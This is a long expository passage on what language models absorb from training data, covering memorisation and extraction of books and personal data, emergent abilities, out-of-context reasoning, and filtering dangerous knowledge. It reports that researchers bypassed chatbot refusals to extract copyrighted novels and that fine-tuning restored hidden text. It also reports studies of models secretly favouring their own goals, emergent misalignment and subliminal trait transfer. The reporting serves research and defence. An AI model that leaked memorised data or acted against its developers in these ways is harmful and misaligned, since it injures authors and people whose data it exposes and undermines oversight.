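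The figure that matters depends on the risk. Someone trying to recover a credit card number can check each guess elsewhere, so one success in thousands of attempts is enough. A person who asks once is much less likely to see memorised text.

With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage by luck. To check this, the researchers ran the same test on 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. They counted the emails that the model had at least a 90% chance of producing within 500,000 attempts. This was true of 0.3% of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4% of the training examples, so luck explains little of the result.

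### What makes text easier to extract

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides the classic measurements. It studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, trained on a public corpus called the Pile. Extraction rose with model size, the number of times a passage appeared in the corpus, and prompt length. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points to the extraction rate.

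A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages memorised by 19 percentage points. The researchers deliberately chose many heavily repeated passages, so their absolute rates are far higher than those for typical text. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the whole corpus.

Bigger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could have explained the trend. The team therefore gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

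A longer prompt reveals more of what the model has memorised but, unlike the other two factors, does not change what is in the weights. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. This dependence on prompt length makes casual leaks less likely, since few users type in several hundred words of a training document. It also makes auditing harder, because an auditor without the training data doesn't know which prompts to try.

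Newer work also finds that memorisation rises with model size and repetition. Hayes and colleagues measured greedy rates of 0.76%, 1.3% and 3.07% for Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion weights. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found the same log-linear pattern and added a third property of the text, its structural complexity. Among passages with few copies in the corpus, models of every size memorised complex ones less often. For passages with 10 to 100 copies, the smallest models memorised complex ones slightly more often, perhaps because these models could not reduce the passages to a simpler pattern.

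### How much fits in the weights

Morris and colleagues measured, in bits, how much a model can memorise in total. Recording an outcome that has probability *P* takes −log₂ *P* bits, so a fair coin toss takes one bit.

Suppose a seven-digit phone number appears in the training data. A reference model that captures only the format of phone numbers gives each of the ten million possibilities the same probability, so recording the right one takes about 23 bits. If the trained model gives the right number a probability of one half, recording it with that model takes one bit. The trained model therefore holds about 22 bits about that number. In general, the amount is log₂(*P*trained / *P*reference), or zero if the trained model predicts the text worse than the reference. Anything the reference model can predict, such as the answer to a sum, does not count as memorised.

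To find how much a model can memorise, the researchers trained small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

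At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of capacity per token, too little for the model to contain a copy of its corpus.

The same capacity could still hold about 37,000 novels if it held nothing else, assuming 77,000 words per novel and a cautious 10 bits per word, or 770,000 bits each. We can infer little about any one passage from an average over the corpus. When the researchers moved from random strings to real text, they found that models stored less about individual examples once the data exceeded their capacity, and relied more on general patterns. The repetition results suggest that text that appears hundreds of times can be an exception.

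The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is not universal either. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar test, with random labels, on another family of models and got about 0.8. The models in Morris and colleagues' capacity table have at most 6.9 million weights, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion is a long extrapolation.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

These experiments used open models, many without the post-training that makes a chatbot refuse some requests. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They could not use the 50-token test, because chatbots do not usually continue a text when given its beginning, and the companies do not show users the probabilities needed to calculate *q*.

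The researchers gave each model a sentence or so from the start of a book and asked for an exact continuation. If the reply was close enough to the original text, they kept asking the model to continue. They supplied nothing more from the book, so whatever else the model reproduced had to come from its weights. Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get around their safeguards.

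A chatbot's version of a book may skip a sentence or repeat a page, so the team needed a score that tolerates small differences without counting stock phrases. They called it near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. Software finds runs of words that match the book in the right order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result under 20 words. It then joins runs separated by up to ten words and discards any result under 100. The score is the number of matching words that remain, divided by the length of the book. It is conservative because it excludes even an isolated passage of 99 matching words.

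The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

| Model | Share of the book recovered (nv-recall) | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

This book was among the most successful cases. The researchers tested 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, and mostly chose ones that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most attempts on the copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. Claude reproduced over 94% of this book, *1984*, and the out-of-copyright *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. None of the four models got past the first step for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel. All four also failed on a novel published in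 July 2025, after their training data ended, which is the expected result if the method detects memorisation.

A low percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% of the book that GPT-4.1 reproduced is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which it refused to continue. Despite the refusal, the rest of the book may still be in its weights.

The results in the table can't be used to rank the models because the researchers used different settings for each one and mainly reported the run that recovered the most text. Gemini's score varied widely with the settings. The experiments do establish that at least one commercial model had memorised nearly all of a copyrighted novel and that its safeguards did not stop the researchers from extracting it. The researchers notified the four companies in September 2025, and when they checked again 90 days later, the method still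 worked on some of the systems.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

A second set of experiments had more dramatic results and led to a public argument. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported that fine-tuning, a short further round of training, could make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books. The fine-tuning data did not include the books used in the tests. In one experiment, the models were fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami and then reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

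The team cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, and GPT-4o summarised each excerpt at about half its length. They fine-tuned the models to turn these summaries back into full prose. They then gave the model the summary of each excerpt from a test book and collected 100 outputs per excerpt.

Their score, book memorisation coverage (bmc@5), counts a word in the book as covered if it falls in any run of five or more words that also appears in any output. They removed five-word stretches that also appeared in the prompt, to avoid counting text supplied by the summary. The headline figure of 85–90% is the top of the range on this score.

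Cooper, who had also worked on the study of commercial chatbots, published a critique in September 2026, after current and prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases asked about the paper. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which exceed 460 words, are genuine extraction, but objects to its coverage score.

A five-word match is far shorter than the usual 37 words, and a phrase such as "two cups on the table" could match by coincidence, especially when the software compares an entire book with generated text 100 times its length. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20–51% even though no output had a match longer than 20 words with the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

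The summaries create another problem because they give the model the passage's names, events and distinctive words in their original order. If a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh, a good writer might well produce "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised it. The five-word filter would not remove that sentence, because the summary never uses those words in an unbroken run.

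Cooper argued that Liu and colleagues should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, since any coverage measured on those books would be false. Their paper did include a control in which the models were fine-tuned on machine-written stories, and an earlier abstract described the result as "near-zero extraction". But GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in that control, and Cooper pointed out that the same score can't mean almost no extraction there and extraction of a fifth of a book in the main experiment.

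Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply. A revised version of their paper drops the phrase "near-zero" from its abstract and adds several analyses that bear on the criticism.

One analysis sorts the words covered by matches according to the length of the longest match containing each word. When models fine-tuned on Murakami were tested on other authors, matches covered an average of 48.5% of a book's words. The longest match was five to nine words for 76.6% of the covered words, and at least 50 words for 5.6%. Multiplying the averages suggests that matches of at least 50 words covered roughly 3% of a typical book. The share was much higher for a few books. With GPT-4o, matches of that length covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

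Another new analysis estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The team compared each of 30 books with outputs that the fine-tuned models wrote from summaries of unrelated books. The average score was 11.1%, well below the main results. This comparison helps check for matches caused by stock phrases, but not for those caused by names and events in a book's own summary.

The team also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match. This supports the view that the long matches come from memory, which Cooper had not disputed. It provides little evidence about the source of the five- to nine-word matches that make up most of the coverage.

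Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% when it worked from summaries of the right books, which is some evidence that summaries alone don't produce high scores. But fine-tuned models scored 11.1% with summaries of the wrong books, so fine-tuning itself probably makes accidental matches more common, for example by making the prose more like a published novel. Only a test on recent books would separate these effects.

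Cooper is therefore right that the headline percentages do not measure how much of a book the models memorised. The paper's broader point, that post-training can hide memorised text without removing it, has better support. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B, which has public weights from before and after post-training. Before post-training, coverage was 92.0% and the longest match was 2,680 words, far too long to be coincidence or summary. After post-training, coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

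The team also searched for the long matches in two web corpora, including the one used to train Olmo 3, to see where the text might have come from. About 90% of the matches longer than 150 words had no exact copy in either corpus. When the team ignored differences in case and punctuation, only 13% had no copy, so many passages are on the web in slightly altered form. But 80 of the 81 test books are in at least one of two large pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis, so the models could plausibly have learned some of them from complete copies.

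### Personal data

The same mechanisms apply to personal information, which is often short and easy to verify. Hayes and colleagues took phone numbers that appear repeatedly in the Pile, used the text before each one as the prompt, and found that numbers with more copies were easier to extract. Greedy decoding also underestimated the risk most for these numbers. Someone's contact details may appear on hundreds of pages because a website prints them in every footer, so repetition doesn't show that the person wanted them to spread.

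It is harder to tell whether a model has memorised a short string than a passage from a novel. An email address often contains its owner's name and employer, so a model given both might guess the address without having memorised it. Luo, Yu and colleagues note in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) that such cues in a prompt can inflate estimates of memorisation.

Their own study compared ordinary language models, which generate text from left to right, with diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. Given the same prompts, the diffusion models leaked much less personal data. The number of steps also mattered, and in one example a diffusion model recovered an email address correctly only when it filled in the blanks a few at a time. Filling in many blanks at once is faster, but it gives the model less correct text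 to build on, so the model is less likely to reproduce the original exactly.

### Defences and their costs

Removing duplicates from the corpus is the easiest defence, since developers already do it to improve their models. It reduces memorisation but does not end it, and Carlini and colleagues could still extract some passages that had only a few copies in the corpus. Famous books are especially hard to deduplicate because reviews, fan sites and study guides quote different parts of them, so no two of those pages look like duplicates.

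Output filters compare what a model generates with a store of protected text and block close matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro had such a filter, and Liu and colleagues sometimes received an empty reply with a notice naming the book. The filter lowered some of Gemini's scores, but Ahmed and colleagues still recovered most of a Harry Potter novel from the same model. A filter requires the company to keep some record of the text it wants to block, and it protects only the company's own service. It doesn't change the weights, so it offers no protection once someone has a copy of them.

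Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record from the data barely changes the probability of any outcome. Formally, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

where small values of ε and δ mean strong protection. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each training example can change the weights and then adding random noise to every update. If no single record matters much, the model can't have memorised one that appears only once.

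Google's VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights released in 2025, is the best-known language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is 2, so including a given sequence of 1,024 tokens in the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4, apart from a tiny δ. Google found no detectable memorisation in the 50-token test, but said the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

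The main drawbacks of differential privacy are lower model quality and extra computation. It also does not prevent a model from memorising text that appears many times in the training data, as Carlini and colleagues point out. If a phone number appears in 500 records, removing one makes little difference, because the model can still learn the number from the other 499.

Developers who discover a problem after training have fewer options. Deleting a document from the corpus doesn't change an existing model, as the withdrawal of LAION-5B showed. Retraining without the document removes its influence for certain, but developers must pay for pretraining again. Machine unlearning refers to cheaper methods meant to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, often by training it further so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted text.

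It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. In the Llama experiment, which studied ordinary post-training rather than unlearning, the model had low scores afterwards, but fine-tuning it on another author's novels brought back much of the books' text. A tester who saw only the low scores might have concluded that the books were gone. A convincing test should therefore include fine-tuning the model after unlearning.

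### Memorisation in court

Courts have begun to decide whether memorised text counts as a copy, and they disagree. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to users both counted as reproduction under copyright law. The court accepted that an exception for text and data mining covers preparing training data, but not the training itself.

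The evidence came from simple prompts, such as requests for a song's lyrics or chorus. GEMA's team had switched off web search, so the lyrics had to come from the model's weights. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that the court found large parts of the lyrics almost identical to the originals. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* gives a more sceptical account, describing one match of just over 70 words, one of 25, and some of only about 15.

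Most of those matches are shorter than 37 words, but that threshold is meant for cases where nobody knows whether the text was in the training data or whether the match is a coincidence. Here, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and a model asked for a particular song is unlikely to output 25 consecutive words of it by chance. The short matches are good evidence that the model memorised some of the lyrics, though not that it memorised the whole song.

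OpenAI appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported the company's argument that the court misunderstood the models, which learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that can simply be called up. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The same regional court went further in 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a company whose AI generates songs. Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright by AI music firm* reported that the court found Suno had broken US law by training on the songs in the United States, and German law by storing and reproducing them in Europe. Suno disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering an appeal. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026),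 the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail but still counts as a copy.

That conflicts with a November 2025 ruling by the High Court in London. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the court found that Stable Diffusion does not itself store the images used to train it. The difference matters because copyright is territorial. Liu and colleagues, one of whom is a law professor, point out that if the weights contain copies, a developer that trains in one country could be liable wherever it distributes the model.

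In the United States, the main question is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. In 2025, two federal judges found, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, that training on books can be fair use, with limits. *Bartz* ended in a settlement after the judge declined to extend the defence to Anthropic's pirated copies. The authors who sued had not shown in either case that the models could output substantial parts of their books. As of January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues listed these as the only two US cases of this kind decided. Memorisation was also an issue in lawsuits by The New York Times and by music publishers.

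Evidence of extraction could therefore change later cases, especially if the output can replace the original. Liu and colleagues argue that their results show this danger. Cooper replies that their method produces scattered fragments that can't be put in order without a copy of the book, and that generating them cost roughly $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. The Gemini run is probably stronger evidence for authors. It cost $2.44, needed only a novel's opening words, and returned three quarters of the book in order.

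## Abilities and attitudes that models pick up from broad data

A model learns languages, arithmetic, facts and ways of behaving in conversation from its corpus, as well as passages it can repeat word for word. Developers choose the corpus, but they choose hardly any of these things individually, because the model learns whatever helps to predict the text.

### Why text prediction produces unplanned abilities

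Web text records nearly every kind of mental work, and predicting it well often requires doing some of that work. A model that learns a method for addition, rather than memorising the sums in its corpus, can also predict sums that are not there. Similarly, a model that can follow a plot will better predict the last page of a detective story.

A model may learn an ability from little text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained scraps of French, such as the quoted phrase "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". Researchers later found that they could get the model to produce basic French.

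### Sudden jumps and the choice of measure

As developers train larger models on more text, the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls smoothly, but scores on particular tasks have not always improved as smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one arithmetic test, scores stayed close to zero until models reached a certain size, 13 billion weights for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA, and then rose sharply. Some techniques also worked only above a certain size. For example, getting a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only at around 100 billion weights.

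A language model's failure on a test can be misleading. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can distinguish different meanings of a word, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

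The main reply came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights *N*. The chance of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. If an answer has *L* tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*ᴸ. The table below works this out for an invented family of models that answer sums with five-digit results, where each tenfold increase in size halves the loss.

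| Relative size | Loss per digit | Chance that one digit is right | Average digits wrong | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the start. But a researcher who accepts only perfect answers and has only 100 questions would probably score the smallest model at zero and conclude that it cannot add at all.

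Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether sudden gains in ability depend on how the GPT-3 family of models is scored. The ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only exact answers. When they scored the same outputs by how many digits needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image models seem to gain sudden abilities by changing how they scored them.

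Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of the tasks where scores jumped, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not changed.

Later work suggests that scoring does not fully explain why abilities appear suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two collections of multiple-choice exam questions to test models throughout pretraining. The probability that a model assigned to the correct answer is a continuous measure, yet it began to rise only once the pretraining loss had dropped below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including one of vocabulary, and presents them as a sign of real reorganisation inside the model.

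All-or-nothing measures are often the relevant ones for assessing risk. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a break-in that fails at the fourth of five steps gains the attacker little. Measures that give partial credit are still valuable because they can show that a model is improving while its rate of complete success is near zero, but only if someone is already testing for the ability.

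### How well people can predict abilities

Researchers disagree about how much to trust such forecasts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple curve as pretraining compute increases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and notes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. Both could be right if popular benchmarks scale more reliably than the average task.

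*Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a regularity it calls perplexity-capability correspondence. Models that predict text equally well tend to have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to know in advance. This would help a developer who already has one model at a given level anticipate the abilities of another, but it would not help the first developer to reach that level.

Post-training makes a model's abilities even harder to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to evidence that post-training often brings out abilities a model already had, so models with similar amounts of pretraining can perform very differently. An accurate forecast for a pretrained model may therefore not apply to the chatbot built from it. All these methods also predict scores only on existing tests, so they miss any ability that nobody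 has thought to test for.

### Facts that no single document states

A model can also learn facts that appear in none of its training documents. In out-of-context reasoning, it combines information from separate documents during training and later uses the result without any of those documents in its context.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, identified only by a code number. One distance places the unnamed city on a circle, and several together fix its position. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as which country it is in, without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models trained on individual coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs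 and outputs could define the function that connected them. The results were unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

Deleting every sentence that states a fact may not keep a model from learning the fact if other sentences in the training data imply it.

Acting on what the training documents describe is harder. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this with an invented world that the models could not already know about. A model had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, it read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules. The researchers then fine-tuned it on examples that demonstrated five of the rules.

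GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, followed the charter 53% of the time in cases that depended on the other two rules, compared with 19% for a version that had read unrelated documents. The figures for a model with 27 billion weights were 37% and 26%. Many of the charter documents contained worked examples, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced the examples of those two rules with general descriptions. Reading about a rule made the models more likely to follow it, but practice was much more reliable.

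### What models learn about AI from text about AI

Web corpora contain a lot of text about AI, including research papers on how AI systems might deceive people and descriptions of films about murderous computers. A chatbot usually learns in post-training that it is an AI, so it might apply what it has learned about AIs to itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

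The first model learned from an ordinary web corpus of 550 billion tokens. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI with a keyword filter, which cut about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. These documents made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

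The test put each model in the role of an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. One question asked the model to design its successor, which it could make loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to new situations. The rates below show how often the pretrained models chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that went against their developers' intentions.

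| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The comparison on the matched questions is a little unfair, because the added documents covered the same scenarios as the test, with about 2,800 documents for each question. But the advantage was also large on the held-back questions. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the added stories show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered corpus contains hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

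The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding more of them had no effect on the held-out questions. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter also removed negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, and the researchers replaced the removed text with repeats of other documents. Either change might have contributed to the improvement.

The benefits of training on good examples lasted through post-training. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one trained on good examples 9%. Developers may not need to train a model from scratch. Without that prompt, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time when the good examples were added only in the last 1% of training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. Adding the good examples lowered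 scores on seven benchmarks of general ability by an average of two to four percentage points. Surprisingly, the model given extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training, perhaps because post-training could more easily correct behaviour that the model already represented clearly.

The models were small and chose between two written options. A model that picks the right option in a test may behave differently as an agent with real tools. The post-training was also simple, and its safety examples mostly dealt with harmful requests from users rather than AIs that deceive their developers.

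Later training can easily override attitudes that a model picked up from earlier documents. In the shipping experiments, Baines and colleagues also trained models on documents about dispatchers who only maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the charter and profit models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship, so the examples were consistent with either motive. When the two motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to support the opposite motive. After this, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time.

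In conversation, both versions of the charter model described the charter and expressed support for it about equally. The team trained some models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy. Some of these models quoted the charter in their written reasoning but still chose profit. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor test of how it will act.

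The two studies are consistent if attitudes from pretraining survive mainly in unusual cases where post-training gives no guidance, as the planted triggers described earlier do. Those cases are also the hardest to test.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Attitudes can also spread from a narrow set of examples to situations that seem unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

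The apparent intention behind the code mattered. The same insecure code did not have this effect when the training requests explained that the user wanted it for a computer security class. One plausible explanation is that the first model learned to act like someone who would secretly harm a user, and that this character also shaped its other answers.

The strength of the effect depends on the model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an increase in misaligned answers of about 300-fold for GPT-4o but about tenfold for Qwen-2.5, an open model. Tice and colleagues cite later work that found the effect in realistic post-training, not only with artificial datasets. They also found in tests that their stories about well-behaved AI did not protect a model against it. They list inoculation prompting among the best defences. It uses the same principle as the security class, in that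 the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model does not learn to produce it unasked.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a trait can spread through data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment spread the same way, even after they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

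The transfer failed when the two models came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers reflect small quirks of one set of weights, not a message about owls that any reader could decode, and that training on them shifts similar weights in the same direction. The need for a shared base model limits the risk from random AI-written pages on the web, but developers often train new models on text from their own earlier ones. If the old and new models share a base, checking that text for objectionable content will not reliably stop a trait from passing between them.

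### Removing knowledge before training

Data filtering, the removal of chosen material from a corpus before training, is more promising for keeping dangerous knowledge out of models than for keeping out unwanted attitudes. The corpus pipelines described earlier filter mainly for quality, but the same methods can remove material on a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models with little knowledge of topics related to biological weapons that were otherwise normal.

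A language model first compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 relevant papers. The filter kept any document that contained fewer than two of the terms, which was more than 90% of the corpus. A classifier could then examine the rest and keep harmless documents, such as ordinary biology texts. This pipeline used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that contained two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

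The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and tested them with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four options gave a score of 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version of the test, in which a model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on that version, and filtering did not lower their scores on general tests.

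Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so the team also measured how well the filtering held up under further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

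The researchers went beyond filtering and tried to teach the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the relevant papers with errors, then added these versions to the training data. This gave no clear benefit and often backfired by raising the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

The most important limit of filtering was that models could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in the context. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Filtering had kept the facts out of their weights, but the rest of the corpus had taught them to understand technical passages. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore use much of what its developers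 had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read a retrieved passage directly, so the model might add little. This is reasonable for a single abstract, but less so for an agent that can find and combine many sources. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering the training data. No combination of the two defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

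Filtering seems to work less well against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text can be easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering removes precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas being rude requires no special knowledge. That would also explain why good examples worked better than filtering in the experiments on text about AI.

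### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing a whole document from the training data because of one dangerous paragraph also discards the rest of it, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in a corpus of educational web pages. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

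The researchers measured the effect by comparing the computing used to train a filtered model with the amount an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, an ordinary model would need about 1/7,000 as much computing to match the placeholder method and about 1/30 as much to match the filtering of whole documents. The gap between filtered and ordinary models widened as the models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from two medical exams, but their scores held up in unrelated subjects and fell only slightly in biology.

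A model without medical knowledge may still answer medical questions with confident nonsense, so developers would want it to refuse them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused unseen medical questions twice as often as an ordinary model, without refusing many more harmless ones. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Perhaps the placeholder model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, the method would not help a developer who wanted a model to answer some medical questions and refuse others. The researchers did find that filtered models were worse at telling branches of medicine apart.

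In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical 20% of a corpus, by token count, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one reversed step on the most strongly medical documents to make the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to match an unfiltered model on similar papers.

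At about one billion weights, recovery took 2.09 million tokens for a suppressed model, roughly 20 times the 0.1 million needed for a model with filtering alone. The ratio was only about three for the smallest model, which had 113 million weights, so suppression may become more useful at larger scales. But 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of 20 novels, and no method in the study prevented recovery. On medical exam questions, suppression also lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of the longest attacks.

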